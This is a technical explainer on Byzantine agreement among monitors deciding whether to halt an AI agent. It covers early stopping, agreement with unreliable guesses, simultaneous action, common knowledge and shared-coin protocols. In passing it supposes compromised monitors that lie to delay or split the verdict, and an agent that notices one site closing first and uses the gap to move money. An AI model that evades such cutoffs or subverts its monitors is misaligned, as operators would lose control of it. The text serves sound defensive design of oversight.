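The t + 1 bound describes only the worst run, but flooding, signature chains and phase-king take their full number of rounds even if nothing fails. A hundred monitors that must withstand 33 failures would exchange messages for 34 rounds when all of them work. An *early-stopping* protocol ends sooner when f, the number of failures that actually occur, is small, although no monitor knows f. Dolev, Reischuk and Strong (1990) proved in *Early Stopping in Byzantine Agreement* that, for every f up to t, any deterministic protocol has a run with f failures that lasts at least f + 2 rounds, or t + 1 rounds if that is fewer. When nothing fails, the hundred monitors could finish after two rounds instead of 34.

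With early stopping, monitors may finish in different rounds, and a monitor that finishes early cannot determine whether the others have finished too. Early stopping is therefore unsuitable when all monitors must act on the verdict at the same moment.

### Knowing the verdict one round before it is safe to stop

Suppose the seven monitors can fail only by crashing, and one vote to halt is enough to halt the agent. In round one, A receives votes from all six other monitors, and only B votes to halt. A now has all seven votes and can decide "halt". But A must still pass B's vote on in round two, because B may have crashed right after sending it to A, before it reached C to G. If nothing failed, the others already have the vote and the second round was unnecessary, but no monitor could have detected that in time.

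When monitors do crash, a monitor can decide after the first round in which it detects no new crash. In that round it receives messages from every monitor still able to send, so it has all the information that any of them had. With f crashes, it can detect new ones in at most f rounds, so it decides by round f + 1 and sends its last messages in round f + 2. A monitor that decides in round t + 1 doesn't need the extra round, because by then the others also have enough information to decide.

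Castañeda, Gonczarowski and Moses (2014), in *Unbeatable Consensus*, found that monitors can often decide sooner still. In their basic protocol, a monitor decides "halt" as soon as it casts a vote to halt, even before any messages are sent, or receives one from another monitor. It decides "continue" once it can rule out that any running monitor has cast or received such a vote. A *hidden path*, a chain of crashing monitors that might have relayed a vote to another monitor but not to this one, can prevent it from ruling this out.

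Suppose a group must tolerate more than two crashes, and D misses a message from A in round one, B in round two and E in round three. Under the simple rule, D keeps waiting because it noticed a new crash in each round. But if C reports in round three what B sent it in round two, D has accounted for what every monitor knew at the end of round one. If no monitor knew of a vote to halt at that point, none can learn of one later, so D can decide "continue". Castañeda and colleagues show that this can save up to t − 3 rounds compared with the best earlier protocols. They also prove that no protocol can be faster than theirs in one run without being slower in another.

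These decisions are risky when monitors act on the verdict themselves. A could cut off the agent's access after round one and then crash before telling anyone about B's vote, while the others let the agent continue. This doesn't violate agreement as defined earlier, which covers only correct monitors. *Uniform consensus* is stricter and requires a monitor's decision to match the others' even if that monitor later crashes. In this example, A would have to wait until round two before acting.

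### Reaching the bound when monitors can lie

Compromised monitors don't raise the minimum above f + 2, but researchers took 25 years to find a practical protocol that achieves it for every permitted group size. Dolev, Reischuk and Strong's algorithm works only if n is greater than both 4t and 2t² − 2t + 2. It therefore needs at least nine monitors to tolerate two failures, which excludes the running example, and at least 2,115 to tolerate 33.

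Abraham and Dolev recount the attempts that followed. Berman, Garay and Perry reached the bound for every n above 3t, but their messages grew exponentially. Garay and Moses kept the messages small and first claimed f + 2 rounds, but their final paper proved only f + 5. They wrote that they believed f + 2 should be possible. The obstacle was their rule tying one verdict to even rounds and the other to odd rounds. Abraham and Dolev could not see how to reach f + 2 under that rule, so they replaced it.

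Their protocol keeps the branching records of who reported what about whom. It changes how a monitor settles a branch such as "what B said about G's vote":

- A monitor looks at two further levels of reports, where earlier protocols looked at one. It counts C's support for B's report only if enough others confirm what C passed on. This helps ensure that when one correct monitor settles a branch, the others settle it the same way within two more rounds.
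- Once a branch is settled, the monitor overwrites everything below it with the same value, even reports from correct colleagues. Otherwise leftover disagreement about a minor report could spread upwards and change the verdict.
- Overwriting can itself leave two monitors with different values for one report. A second rule therefore accepts one supporter fewer than the usual n − t, or four instead of five in a group of seven.

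Monitors also exchange lists of colleagues they have caught lying. In a group of seven, a monitor ignores F once it has three lists naming F. With five, it knows that every correct monitor now ignores F. When a colleague that nobody has caught falls silent, the others assume it has finished and fill in its missing reports with the values they already hold.

As in Garay and Moses's protocol, a background vote ends the run once too many compromised monitors have been exposed, so the adversary can expose three or more at once only a few times. If the adversary exposes two and then pauses, the attack is harder to handle because the records grow without bringing that vote closer. Abraham and Dolev added a rule for this case that settles the disputed branch on a default value. Their protocol finishes in f + 2 or t + 1 rounds, whichever is fewer, for every n above 3t, with messages of polynomial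 size.

| Failures that occur (f) | 7 monitors, t = 2, crashes only: verdict known by round | 7 monitors, t = 2, crashes or lies: last round | 100 monitors, t = 33: last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Fixed-length protocol, any f | 3 | 3 | 34 |

With seven monitors, early stopping saves one round, and only if no monitor fails. In general, it helps when there are at least two fewer failures than the design tolerates, so it matters most in large groups.

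The protocol also has a stronger form of validity. The group can reach a verdict other than the default only if at least t + 1 correct monitors started with it. Suppose the default is "halt" and three of the five correct monitors detect a danger. Two compromised monitors can no longer make the group choose "continue", because that verdict needs three correct supporters and has only two.

### Guessing who is compromised

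In the phase-king example, two compromised kings kept the group divided for six rounds. If the others had known whom to distrust, they could have made C the first king and agreed in round three. *Byzantine Agreement with Predictions* (Ben-David, Dzulfikar and colleagues, 2025) examines how much such knowledge can help if it is unreliable. Its motivating example is security products that watch a network and flag suspicious behaviour. These products make mistakes, and one of the researchers reports that eBay once wrongly suspected them of illicit activity while they were browsing auctions.

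In this model, each monitor receives a guess about whether each member of the group is "correct" or "compromised", and different monitors may receive different guesses. W is the total number of wrong guesses given to correct monitors. (The papers call it B, which is a monitor's name here.) W/n is roughly the number of colleagues an average monitor misjudges.

Ben-David and colleagues proved that the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to the smaller of W/n and f, plus a constant. Agreement takes a fixed number of rounds if the guesses are perfect, however many monitors are compromised, and at most a constant factor longer than early stopping if the guesses are useless.

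Wrong guesses can add rounds because they let an adversary keep compromised monitors unsuspected. All n − f correct monitors must guess wrong about a compromised monitor for it to stay unsuspected, so W wrong guesses can hide about W/(n − f) of them. The adversary can leave the others silent from the start and use the hidden ones to prolong the run, as it would in a group without any guesses. The exact minimum number of rounds is the smallest of f + 2, t + 1, W/(n − f) + 2 and W/(n − t) + 1, with the fractions rounded down. Seven monitors with two compromised need one round if every guess is right, two with five wrong guesses and three with ten. Ten wrong guesses are enough for all five correct monitors to trust both compromised ones, so the guesses no longer save any rounds.

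### From guesses to a verdict

The monitors first vote on their guesses. Each monitor sends its guesses to everyone, then trusts another monitor if more than half of the group vouches for it. This takes one round and corrects isolated mistakes. For example, if only D wrongly trusts A, then A and B can also falsely vouch for A, but A gets only three votes out of seven, so D stops trusting it.

If D and E both trust A, the vote can go wrong when A and B vouch for A in their messages to D but accuse A in their messages to the rest. D then counts four votes and trusts A, while E counts two and does not. In general, the adversary can cause a colleague to be misjudged in this way only if at least n/2 − f correct monitors guessed wrong about that colleague. The number of misjudged colleagues, k, is therefore at most W/(n/2 − f).

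Each monitor now ranks its colleagues, listing those it trusts first, in a fixed order such as alphabetical, and the suspects last. The protocol for unsigned messages runs in phases of five rounds. In each phase, a monitor listens only to the next 3k + 1 monitors on its list, which act as joint leaders. The first two rounds test whether the group already agrees, as in the first two rounds of phase-king. In the third round, the leaders try to bring the group to agreement, and the last two rounds repeat the test.

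The monitors' lists differ only slightly, so at least 2k + 1 correct leaders appear in everybody's block. A compromised monitor that has gained someone's trust can appear in at most two consecutive phases, so k such monitors can spoil at most 2k phases. The protocol runs 2k + 1 phases, so in at least one of them everyone listens only to correct monitors, and that phase produces agreement.

The monitors don't know k, so they start with an estimate of k = 1 and double it at each stage. Each stage runs an ordinary early-stopping protocol and then the protocol that uses the guesses, cutting each off after the same fixed number of rounds. The monitors test for agreement before, between and after these attempts. If they already agree, they all keep their verdict and ignore whatever an unfinished attempt produces. If the stage is long enough for either f or k, the group agrees, and the monitors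 stay for one more stage to help stragglers. Because each stage is about twice as long as the one before, the failed stages together add only a constant factor to the number of rounds.

The guesses affect only the speed of this scheme. Even if an attacker controls the security tool and all its guesses are wrong, the early-stopping protocol eventually gets a stage long enough for it to finish.

The first algorithms had two serious limits. Without signatures, all the blocks of leaders must fit among the trusted monitors, which requires (2k + 1)(3k + 1) + k to be at most n − t. For k = 1 and t = 2, that means at least 15 monitors, so the running example is too small. A hundred monitors with t = 33 can handle k = 2 but not k = 3. More generally, k can grow only with the square root of n, and W with n to the power 1.5, before the guesses stop bringing any benefit.

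With signatures, Ben-David and colleagues' method can handle any number of wrong guesses, as long as t stays below half of the group by a fixed margin. Each monitor signs a certificate for each of the 2k + 1 monitors at the top of its list. Monitors that receive t + 1 signatures form a committee with at most k compromised members and at least k + 1 correct ones. The committee runs signature chains that need to tolerate only k failures, so the attempt takes k + 3 rounds. But the number of messages grows with n³ instead of n².

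### A hundred monitors, and ten thousand

Suppose 20 of 100 monitors are compromised and the design allows for 33. A security tool sends every monitor the same list, which names 18 of the 20 and no correct monitors. Each of the 80 correct monitors therefore has two wrong guesses, so W is 160. The best early-stopping protocol needs up to 22 rounds without the list, and the list lowers the theoretical minimum to three.

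The 2025 algorithm takes far more rounds than that. The vote on the guesses leaves k at 2. The unsigned protocol takes 5(2k + 1) rounds, which is 15 for k = 1 and 25 for k = 2. If the first stage allows 15 rounds for each attempt and the second allows 30, and the tests take six rounds per stage, the monitors may not know the verdict until round 103. They then stay for another stage of 126 rounds. At this size, the monitors would do better to ignore the guesses and use early stopping alone.

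The result is different when 3,000 of 10,000 monitors are compromised and the tool again misses two. Early stopping alone can take 3,002 rounds, while the protocol with guesses still reaches the verdict by round 103. The proofs establish how the number of rounds grows but omit the constant factors that determine whether a group of realistic size finishes sooner.

### More wrong guesses, fewer bits

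Good guesses do not reduce the number of messages in the same way. Ben-David and colleagues proved that even if every guess is right, some runs need a number of messages proportional to n + t², as they would without guesses. A monitor can't verify that its guesses are right, so it still has to hear from enough other monitors. The proof assumes that monitors may receive different guesses, and it leaves open whether giving them all the same list could allow fewer messages.

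Voting on the guesses adds data, because each of the n monitors sends n guesses to every other monitor. This comes to about a million bits for 100 monitors, which is trivial, but about a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes, for 10,000.

Dufay and Dzulfikar (2026) removed both this overhead and the limit on wrong guesses in *Predictions Can Only Help! Communication Efficient Byzantine Agreement with Predictions*, whose conference version Seth Gilbert co-authored. Their protocol divides the monitors into overlapping groups, each of which elects one leader. Each monitor sends a group's members only the names of the first ten monitors in that group that it trusts. The members choose the first name with support from more than half of all monitors, and everyone accepts the leader that most of the group's members report. The leaders then run an ordinary agreement protocol among themselves and announce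 the result.

This works if more than two thirds of the groups elect a correct leader whom every correct monitor recognises. Dufay and Dzulfikar assign monitors to groups using a graph that spreads compromised and misjudged members almost evenly. At least five sixths of the groups then have a correct majority and no badly misjudged member. Such a group can fail to elect a common leader only if monitors hold at least n wrong guesses about its members, so few groups can fail this way.

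Signatures simplify the elections. Each monitor sends a signature to every other monitor it trusts. A monitor that has signatures from more than half the group combines them into one short proof and sends it to all the others. After these two rounds, electing leaders takes no further messages.

| Protocol | Wrong guesses it can use | Bits sent, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, unsigned | up to order n^1.5 | n³ |
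| 2025, signed | any number | n⁴ |
| May 2026, unsigned | any number | n² |
| May 2026, signed | any number | n² |
| November 2026, unsigned | any number | n² × (1 + the smaller of W/n and f) |

The figures leave out logarithmic factors, the length of signatures, and large constants. In Dufay and Dzulfikar's unsigned protocol, the number of groups is at least twelve times the current guess for k, multiplied by the number of groups each monitor may belong to. They prove that this last number is constant but don't calculate it. A hundred monitors may be too few to form the groups.

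*A Simple Phase-King Protocol with Predictions* (Giannoulea, Papadoulis and colleagues, 2026) avoids the graphs but requires somewhat more communication. Each attempt has two kings. One comes from a fixed rotation, and the monitors choose the other based on their guesses. To choose, every monitor proposes the first colleague on its list that it trusts, and it may later move down the list but never back up.

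In the example where D alone still trusts A after the vote, D proposes A, and C, E, F and G propose C. D sees at least t + 1 = 3 proposals for C or later names. At least one of them must come from a correct monitor that has already passed over A, so D moves on to C. The two compromised monitors can't move anyone past C, because that takes three proposals, so all five correct monitors choose C. To keep the group from getting stuck with a bad king, a monitor proposes the next name it trusts in the following attempt if at least 2t + 1 = 5 proposals name the chosen king or someone later.

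If k monitors are misjudged, all correct monitors choose the same correct king within k + 1 attempts. In the example of a hundred monitors, that means three attempts of a handful of rounds each, which is much closer to the 22 rounds of early stopping than to the 103 rounds of the 2025 scheme.

### Using the guesses to tolerate more failures

An operator could also use the guesses to tolerate more compromised monitors than usual. *Resilient Byzantine Agreement with Predictions* (Dallot, Melnyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is possible but carries a risk that the faster protocols avoid. Suppose seven monitors without signatures receive the same list of suspects, and the operator wants to tolerate three compromised monitors when the list is right. Only five monitors then run the agreement protocol, the four not on the list and one suspect. If the list is right, at most one of these five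 is compromised, which phase-king can handle. The other two monitors adopt the result.

If the list is wrong, two compromised monitors may both be among the five, and agreement can fail. The group can then tolerate only one compromised monitor, whereas without the list it could tolerate any two. Dallot and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this trade-off. When guesses are used to save rounds, the monitors can switch to a slower protocol if the guesses are bad. Here the monitors cannot detect that the protocol has failed, so they don't know when to switch.

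If each monitor has its own list, any protocol that tolerates half of the group being compromised when the lists are right can fail because of a single compromised monitor when they are wrong. A shared list avoids this, but the operator then has to trust whoever sends it, much as it would have to trust a gateway. The list also determines whose votes count. If it wrongly excludes the two monitors that noticed a danger, the other five can agree on "continue" without considering their votes.

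## Acting at the same moment

Early stopping lets a group finish sooner, but its members may finish in different rounds. Whether this matters depends on how they use the verdict. If the seven monitors only need to publish a finding that the agent is unsafe, each can post its signed copy as soon as it is ready, and E's copy appearing a round after A's does little harm. This use requires only *eventual agreement*, in which correct monitors reach the same verdict, possibly in different rounds.

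Cutting off the agent's access is harder if each monitor guards a different site, such as a code repository or a payment system. If A closes the repository one round before B closes the payment system, the agent may notice and use that round to move money. To prevent this, the monitors need *simultaneous agreement*, in which all correct monitors reach the same verdict in the same round and can act on it together. *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (van der Meyden, 2025) mentions two other uses, releasing stock market information fairly and controlling several actuators in an aeroplane or a car.

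Flooding, signature chains and oral messages already meet this stricter requirement, because they always end after exactly t + 1 rounds. Seven monitors with up to two failures, for example, can all act at the end of round three. *Revisiting Simultaneous Consensus with Crash Failures* (Moses and Raynal, 2008) points out that any protocol that finishes within t + 1 rounds becomes simultaneous if monitors that decide early wait until the end of round t + 1 to act. Getting the monitors to act together before then is harder.

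### Why a run without failures still takes t + 1 rounds

When few monitors fail, eventual agreement takes at most f + 2 rounds, where f is the number that fail. Dolev, Reischuk and Strong proved in their 1990 paper on early stopping that simultaneous agreement takes t + 1 rounds in some runs even if nothing fails, where t is the number of failures the system is built to withstand. A hundred monitors built to withstand 33 failures can agree in two rounds when all of them work, but they can need 34 to act at the same moment.

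The proof uses the same chain of runs as the general t + 1 bound. In the first run, all seven monitors vote "halt" and none crashes. Suppose they all halt the agent at the end of round two. From each run to the next, at least one correct monitor sees no change, so it again halts the agent at the end of round two. Correct monitors always act in the same round, so the others must also halt the agent then, even one that noticed a missing message. They would still have to halt the agent in the last run, where all of them vote "continue", which violates validity.

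This argument fails at the first step of the chain if the monitors only have to agree eventually. The monitors that see no change still halt the agent after round two, but the one that notices a missing message may take another round to decide. When all monitors must act at the same moment, that monitor can't decide later than the others, so if any run in the chain needs a third round, they all do.

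### What the monitors must know about each other

The chain also describes what the monitors know. Van der Meyden, in *Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement*, a set of lecture slides, gives a small case with three monitors, A, B and C, of which one may crash. All three vote "halt" and nothing fails, so after one round each monitor has all three votes. But A's knowledge has limits:

1. A can't rule out that B crashed after sending its vote to A but before sending it to C.
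2. If that happened, C doesn't have B's vote and can't rule out that B voted "continue".
3. If B did vote "continue", A received that vote and can't rule out that B is working normally and sent it to everyone.

Each monitor knows that all three voted to halt, but A cannot rule out that C suspects otherwise. Repeating the three steps for the other two votes leads to a run in which all three vote "continue".

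A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains that a fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every run that such a chain can reach, however long. In the example, "somebody voted to halt" is false in the last run of the chain, so it is not common knowledge in the first run, even though each monitor has seen three votes to halt.

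Halpern and Moses illustrate the difference with a puzzle about a group of children, two of whom, Alice and Bob, have muddy foreheads. Each child can see every forehead but their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy and then asks repeatedly whether any child can prove that they are muddy. The first time, nobody can. Alice then reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have answered yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer yes the second time. Every child could already see that the father's announcement was true, but without it Alice would not have known that Bob knew it. Telling each child privately would not have helped. Similarly, an operator who privately sends each monitor the same warning informs them all without letting any of them know that the others were informed.

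Acting together requires common knowledge. If correct monitors always halt the agent together or not at all, then a correct monitor that halts the agent knows that the other correct monitors are halting it too. It also knows that each of them knows this, and so on without end, so the halt is common knowledge at the moment it happens. Since validity rules out a halt when all the monitors voted "continue", it must also be common knowledge by then that at least one monitor voted to halt. *Programming Simultaneous Actions Using Common Knowledge* (Moses and Tuttle, 1987) shows that the reverse also holds, so the monitors can act as soon as the relevant fact is common knowledge. They therefore need as many rounds as it takes for that fact to become common knowledge.

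### Links that may lose any message

Everything so far assumes that messages between correct monitors always arrive. If the links may lose any message, monitors can't guarantee that they will act together, no matter how many rounds they use and even if no monitor ever fails. Halpern and Moses show this with the *coordinated attack* problem, which they credit to Gray. Two generals can defeat an enemy only if they attack together, and they can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture.

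Two monitors face the same problem if A guards one data centre, B guards another, and they must cut off the agent at both or at neither. A sends B the message "halt at noon". A can't safely act until it knows that B received the message, so B sends an acknowledgement. But A is waiting for that acknowledgement, so B can't safely act until it knows that the acknowledgement arrived. A then has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and the exchange never reaches a point where both can safely act, even if every message arrives.

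No cleverer exchange would work. If one did, there would be a shortest exchange that works. The monitor that sends the last message in it acts without knowing whether the message arrived, so it would act even if the message were lost. Since the two always act together, the other monitor would also act without the message. A shorter exchange would therefore work, which is a contradiction. An exchange with no messages can't be shortened, but it would fail because B could not know that A wants to halt the agent. Each message that arrives adds only one level of knowledge, such as "A knows that B knows", and common knowledge requires infinitely many.

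This rules out certainty, but monitors can still come close to it. If each message has an independent 1 percent chance of being lost and A sends five copies, all five will be lost only about once in ten billion attempts. An operator may accept that risk, but no further exchange of messages could remove it completely.

### How early crashes bring joint action forward

If links are reliable and monitors can fail only by crashing, simultaneous agreement is always possible, and the number of rounds depends on when the crashes are discovered. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Byzantine Environment* (Dwork and Moses, 1986) shows that the pattern of crashes determines the exact number. Moses's doctoral thesis, *Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1986), presents the same work in full. In it, he writes that people had often misread the t + 1 bound as meaning that simultaneous agreement can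 never come sooner. Dwork and Moses's protocol was the first that sometimes finished earlier.

Their result depends on a quantity they call *waste*. After each round, count the crashes that the surviving monitors have detected so far, including any that only one of them has noticed, and subtract the number of rounds completed. The waste is the largest of these differences, or zero if none is positive. If at least two monitors are sure to survive, the group can act together at the end of round

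t + 1 − waste

and no protocol can do better. The table shows how this works for seven monitors if up to three may crash, so that t + 1 is 4.

| When survivors detect the crashes | Waste | Round of joint action |
|---|---|---|
| No crashes | 0 | 4 |
| One in round one | 1 − 1 = 0 | 4 |
| One in each of rounds one, two and three | 0 | 4 |
| Two in round one | 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 |
| Three in round two | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 |
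| Three in round one | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 |

A group of seven monitors waits four rounds if none fail, but only two if three crash at the start. The monitors wait until they are sure a *clean round* has occurred, meaning one in which no survivor detects a new crash. In a clean round, all survivors hear from the same monitors, so they end up with the same votes. If nothing fails, round one is clean, but the monitors can't make this common knowledge straight away. They can rely only on the fact that three crashes can spoil at most three rounds, so at least one of the first four must be clean.

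If D detects three crashes in round one, no further crash can happen. D's report therefore reaches every survivor in round two, and each survivor knows that it has reached all the others. They all know that round two must be clean, so they can act. The same reasoning applies whenever the number of detected crashes exceeds the number of rounds. If it exceeds it by j, too few crashes remain to prevent a clean round by round t + 1 − j. The adversary wasted the extra crashes, because it could have caused more delay by spreading them out or not using them.

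A report that a monitor is working doesn't help in the same way as a report of a crash. Moses and Raynal explain that a crash is permanent, so a report of one stays true. A working monitor may crash before the report about it arrives.

Only detected crashes count toward the waste. If three monitors crash just after sending all their round-one messages, the others don't detect the crashes until round two. The waste is then 1, so the survivors must wait until round three to act.

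In the running example, where t is 2, the monitors save a round only if they detect both crashes in round one. Larger groups can save more. If a hundred monitors with t = 33 detect 20 crashes in round one, the waste is 19 and they can act after 15 rounds instead of 34.

Moses and Raynal give a simple protocol in which monitors always act in the earliest possible round. In every round, each monitor sends its current verdict and a list of the monitors it did not hear from in the previous round. In round r, it also counts the crashes detected by the end of the previous round, either by itself or by the monitors it has just heard from. If there are x of them, at most t − x new crashes can be detected from round r on, so at least one of the rounds from r to r + t − x must be clean. The monitor calls r + t − x its *horizon* and acts when the current round reaches the smallest horizon it has calculated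 so far. With t = 3 and no crashes, the horizons are 4, 5, 6 and so on, so it acts in round four. If it learns in round two of three crashes from round one, its horizon is 2 + 3 − 3 = 2, and it acts immediately. All the surviving monitors calculate the same smallest horizon in time to act together because they receive the same reports in the clean round.

No other protocol can act earlier, whatever the votes and crashes. Before round t + 1 − waste, a chain of indistinguishable runs connects the actual run to crash-free runs with every possible combination of votes, so no fact about the votes can be common knowledge.

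Other assumptions about crashes can change these numbers. Moses notes that if monitors always crash at least two at a time, at most t/2 rounds can be spoiled, and t/2 + 1 rounds are enough. If no more than one monitor can crash per round, waste can never build up. The monitors can finish early only when it does, so joint action takes t + 1 rounds in every run.

Joint action is slow only when it must depend on the votes. Dwork and Moses describe a task called *bivalent agreement*, in which both verdicts must be possible but validity need not hold. The monitors can always complete it in two rounds. They could, for example, halt the agent if t crashes were detected in round one and let it continue otherwise. This rule would be useless as a safety verdict because it ignores what the monitors found, but the two-round result disproved a common belief that every non-trivial joint action needs t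 + 1 rounds in the worst case.

### When monitors lose messages or lie

Moses and Tuttle extended the analysis to omission faults. In their general method, each monitor sends everything it has seen in every round until it knows that the relevant fact is common knowledge, and then acts. One of their examples is the "firing squad" problem, in which an outside start signal reaches only some members of a group but all must fire together, as when an outside alarm reaches only monitor A and all the monitors must respond at once. In some runs, the method lets them respond one round after the alarm, and no protocol is faster in any run.

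The difficulty is calculating when a fact has become common knowledge. If faulty monitors fail only to send messages, Moses and Tuttle's method calculates this efficiently, and if they fail only to receive them, the calculation is trivial. If they may fail at both, the problem is NP-hard, so no protocol can always find the earliest possible round in polynomial time unless P = NP. When monitor B doesn't receive a message from monitor C, it can't tell which of them failed, and the missing messages may be consistent with many different sets of faulty monitors. The calculation is efficient if the intended recipient can find out which of them failed.

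A group can avoid the calculation by waiting until round t + 1, which is always enough for omission faults. Small groups may not need to wait. If at most two of seven monitors are faulty, there are only 29 possible sets of faulty monitors, few enough for a computer to check one by one.

Compromised monitors can't lower the t + 1 bound for runs without failures, because they can always behave as if they had crashed. But they can undermine the horizon rule. F could tell A in round two that it had detected crashes that never happened, causing A to act too early. For the running example, it is safer to use signature chains or oral messages and to act at the end of round three.

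Even then, the guarantee covers only correct monitors. If B is the only monitor that can close the payment system and B is compromised, the system stays open whatever the others do. If up to two monitors may be compromised, each site needs at least three monitors that can each close it on their own, so that at least one of them is correct. But a compromised monitor could then close the site for no reason.

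### Acting early with shorter messages

If monitors send everything they have seen in every round, they can act as early as possible, but the messages grow exponentially unless compressed. Van der Meyden's 2025 paper examines what happens when monitors exchange less. It uses a rule in which a monitor chooses a verdict as soon as it knows it is common knowledge that some monitor started with that verdict. If the monitors don't tell each other when they decided or what they chose, this rule decides as early in every run as any protocol that exchanges the same messages can.

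The rule gives a weaker guarantee if monitors may announce that they have decided but not which verdict they chose. No protocol with the same messages can be at least as fast in every run and faster in some, but another protocol may be faster in particular runs. In van der Meyden's counterexample, monitors may fail to send some messages and can discover that they are faulty. The rule makes a faulty monitor decide as soon as it discovers this, but the correct monitors could sometimes finish sooner if the faulty one carried on as normal and kept passing on information.

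*Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange* (Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to monitors whose only possible failure is crashing. In the simplest form of flooding, monitors pass on only the set of verdicts they have heard, and they need t + 1 rounds in every run because the messages carry no information about crashes. If each monitor also counts the messages it fails to receive but doesn't share the count, this helps only when a monitor hears from nobody at all.

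Their own protocol, SendWaste, adds a single number to each message: the sender's estimate of the waste. In each round, a monitor subtracts the round number from the number of messages it did not receive. Its estimate starts at zero and rises to the largest result it has calculated or received from others. The monitors act when the current round reaches t + 1 minus this estimate. They don't have to list which monitors have crashed, so message size doesn't grow with t, unlike in Dwork and Moses's protocol.

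SendWaste can take one round longer than Dwork and Moses's protocol, but never more. Suppose t is 3 and A, B and C crash in round one. If D misses all three messages, it subtracts the round number from the number of missing messages and gets an estimate of 3 − 1 = 2. It sends this estimate to the others in round two, and they all act in that round. But if D misses only A's message, E only B's and F only C's, each counts one missing message, and their estimates stay at zero. In round two, everyone misses three messages and calculates 3 − 2 = 1, so they act in round three. If they had named the missing monitors in their messages, they could have combined their observations and acted in round two.

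### Acting at an agreed clock time

In practice, the timing of a round is only as exact as the monitors' clocks. If the clocks differ by up to 50 milliseconds, monitors that act at the end of round three may do so 50 milliseconds apart. Halpern and Moses conclude that practical systems can't guarantee perfect simultaneity, and so can't achieve common knowledge in the strict sense. They define weaker forms that are often achievable, in which the members of a group all act within a set time of one another or all act eventually. The first form is enough for cutting off an agent if the agent would need longer than that set time to do any harm.

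The simplest way to keep the gap small is to agree in advance on a clock time at which the verdict takes effect. If each round takes one second and the seven monitors start at noon, they can set this time to three seconds after noon. They can then use an early-stopping protocol, and it doesn't matter which monitor reaches the verdict first. But they can't move the time earlier just because nothing has failed. To do that, they would have to agree simultaneously on the new time, which takes t + 1 rounds in a run without failures. With 33 possible failures, a hundred monitors would have to set the time 34 seconds after the start.

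If the sites don't have to close at exactly the same moment, each monitor can act as soon as an early-stopping protocol gives it the verdict. When nothing fails, all the monitors finish within two rounds, so the first and last sites close at most one round apart. This saves only one round with seven monitors but 32 with a hundred. The operator has to decide whether the agent could do more damage during a one-second gap between closures or during half a minute of full access.

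An agreed time doesn't solve the coordinated attack problem, because the message "halt at noon" may never reach B. The two monitors can still guarantee a joint halt if silence means "halt". Suppose both data centres cut off the agent every hour unless A gives permission to continue. A controls its own site directly and sends B the permission for the other. If A detects a danger, it withholds both permissions, and both sites cut off the agent on the hour without needing a message. But if a permission gets lost when there is no danger, B's site cuts off the agent while A's keeps it running.

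## Expected rounds when monitors may toss coins

In a deterministic protocol, an adversary that knows the initial votes can plan which failures will prolong the run to round t + 1. If the monitors toss coins, the best attack depends on tosses that haven't happened yet, so the adversary has to guess. Long runs are still possible, because for any fixed sequence of tosses the protocol behaves like a deterministic one and some pattern of crashes delays it. But the adversary is unlikely to keep guessing correctly. Researchers therefore measure these protocols by their *expected* number of rounds, which is the average over all coin tosses against an adversary that tries to make that average as large as possible.

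### Repeated attempts with a shared coin

Rabin published one of the first such protocols in 1983. It uses a *shared coin*, a random result of "halt" or "continue" that all monitors see and nobody can predict. A trusted dealer could supply it. The version below is from Dufoulon and Pandurangan (2025), in *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary*, and it works without signatures whenever n is at least 3t + 1. The monitors make repeated attempts of two rounds each. For seven monitors, one attempt runs like this:

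1. Every monitor sends its current verdict to all. A monitor that counts the same verdict at least five times, including its own, adopts that verdict and marks it.
2. Every monitor sends its verdict again, with the mark if it has one. A monitor that counts at least five marked messages for a verdict decides on it. With three or four, it adopts the verdict but doesn't decide yet. With fewer, it adopts whatever the coin shows.

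A monitor that has decided sends its verdict once more in the next attempt, to help the others finish.

As in phase-king, two correct monitors can't mark opposite verdicts. The two compromised monitors can supply only two marks, so at most one verdict can collect three in an attempt. Each correct monitor ends the attempt with either that verdict or the coin's. If all correct monitors follow the coin, they agree whatever it shows. Otherwise, the coin matches the verdict with three marks with probability one half, in which case they also all agree.

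Suppose A to D favour halting, E doesn't, and F and G are compromised. In round one, F and G send "halt" to A and "continue" to everyone else. A counts six votes to halt and marks its verdict, while B to E count only four and mark nothing. In round two, F and G send marked "halt" messages to A alone. A counts three marks and keeps "halt", while B to E count one and follow the coin. If the coin shows "halt", all five uncompromised monitors agree and the attack fails. If it shows "continue", only A still holds "halt", and F and G can repeat the attack in the next attempt with the verdicts reversed, but they can keep blocking agreement only if every toss gives the result they need.

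The chance that the correct monitors still disagree after k attempts is at most (1/2)^k. Once they agree, they all decide in the next attempt, so the chance that any of them is still undecided after k attempts is at most (1/2)^(k − 1).

| Attempts | Rounds | Chance that a correct monitor is still undecided, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 16 |
| 11 | 22 | 1 in 1,024 |
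| 17 | 34 | 1 in 65,536 |

On average, the monitors need at most two attempts to agree and one more to decide, for a total of at most six rounds. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the group. With 100 monitors and 33 possible failures, a deterministic protocol needs 34 rounds in the worst case, while a shared coin brings the average to at most six. Seven monitors with two possible failures are better off with the deterministic protocol, which always finishes in three rounds.

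The coin must stay secret until round two. If F and G knew in round one that it would show "continue", they could always help a correct monitor to mark "halt". All monitors must also see the same coin. If B to E each tossed their own coin in the example above, all four would have to get "halt", which has a 1 in 16 chance. In a group of a hundred with 66 monitors tossing, it would practically never happen.

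### A fixed deadline leaves a chance of failure

Monitors that toss coins can't tell in advance when they will finish, and they may finish in different rounds. Katz and Koo (2006) note in *On Expected Constant-Round Protocols for Byzantine Agreement* that no protocol much faster than t rounds can guarantee that all monitors finish in the same round. An operator who wants all seven sites to act on the verdict at an agreed time must therefore set a deadline and accept some risk that the monitors still disagree at that point.

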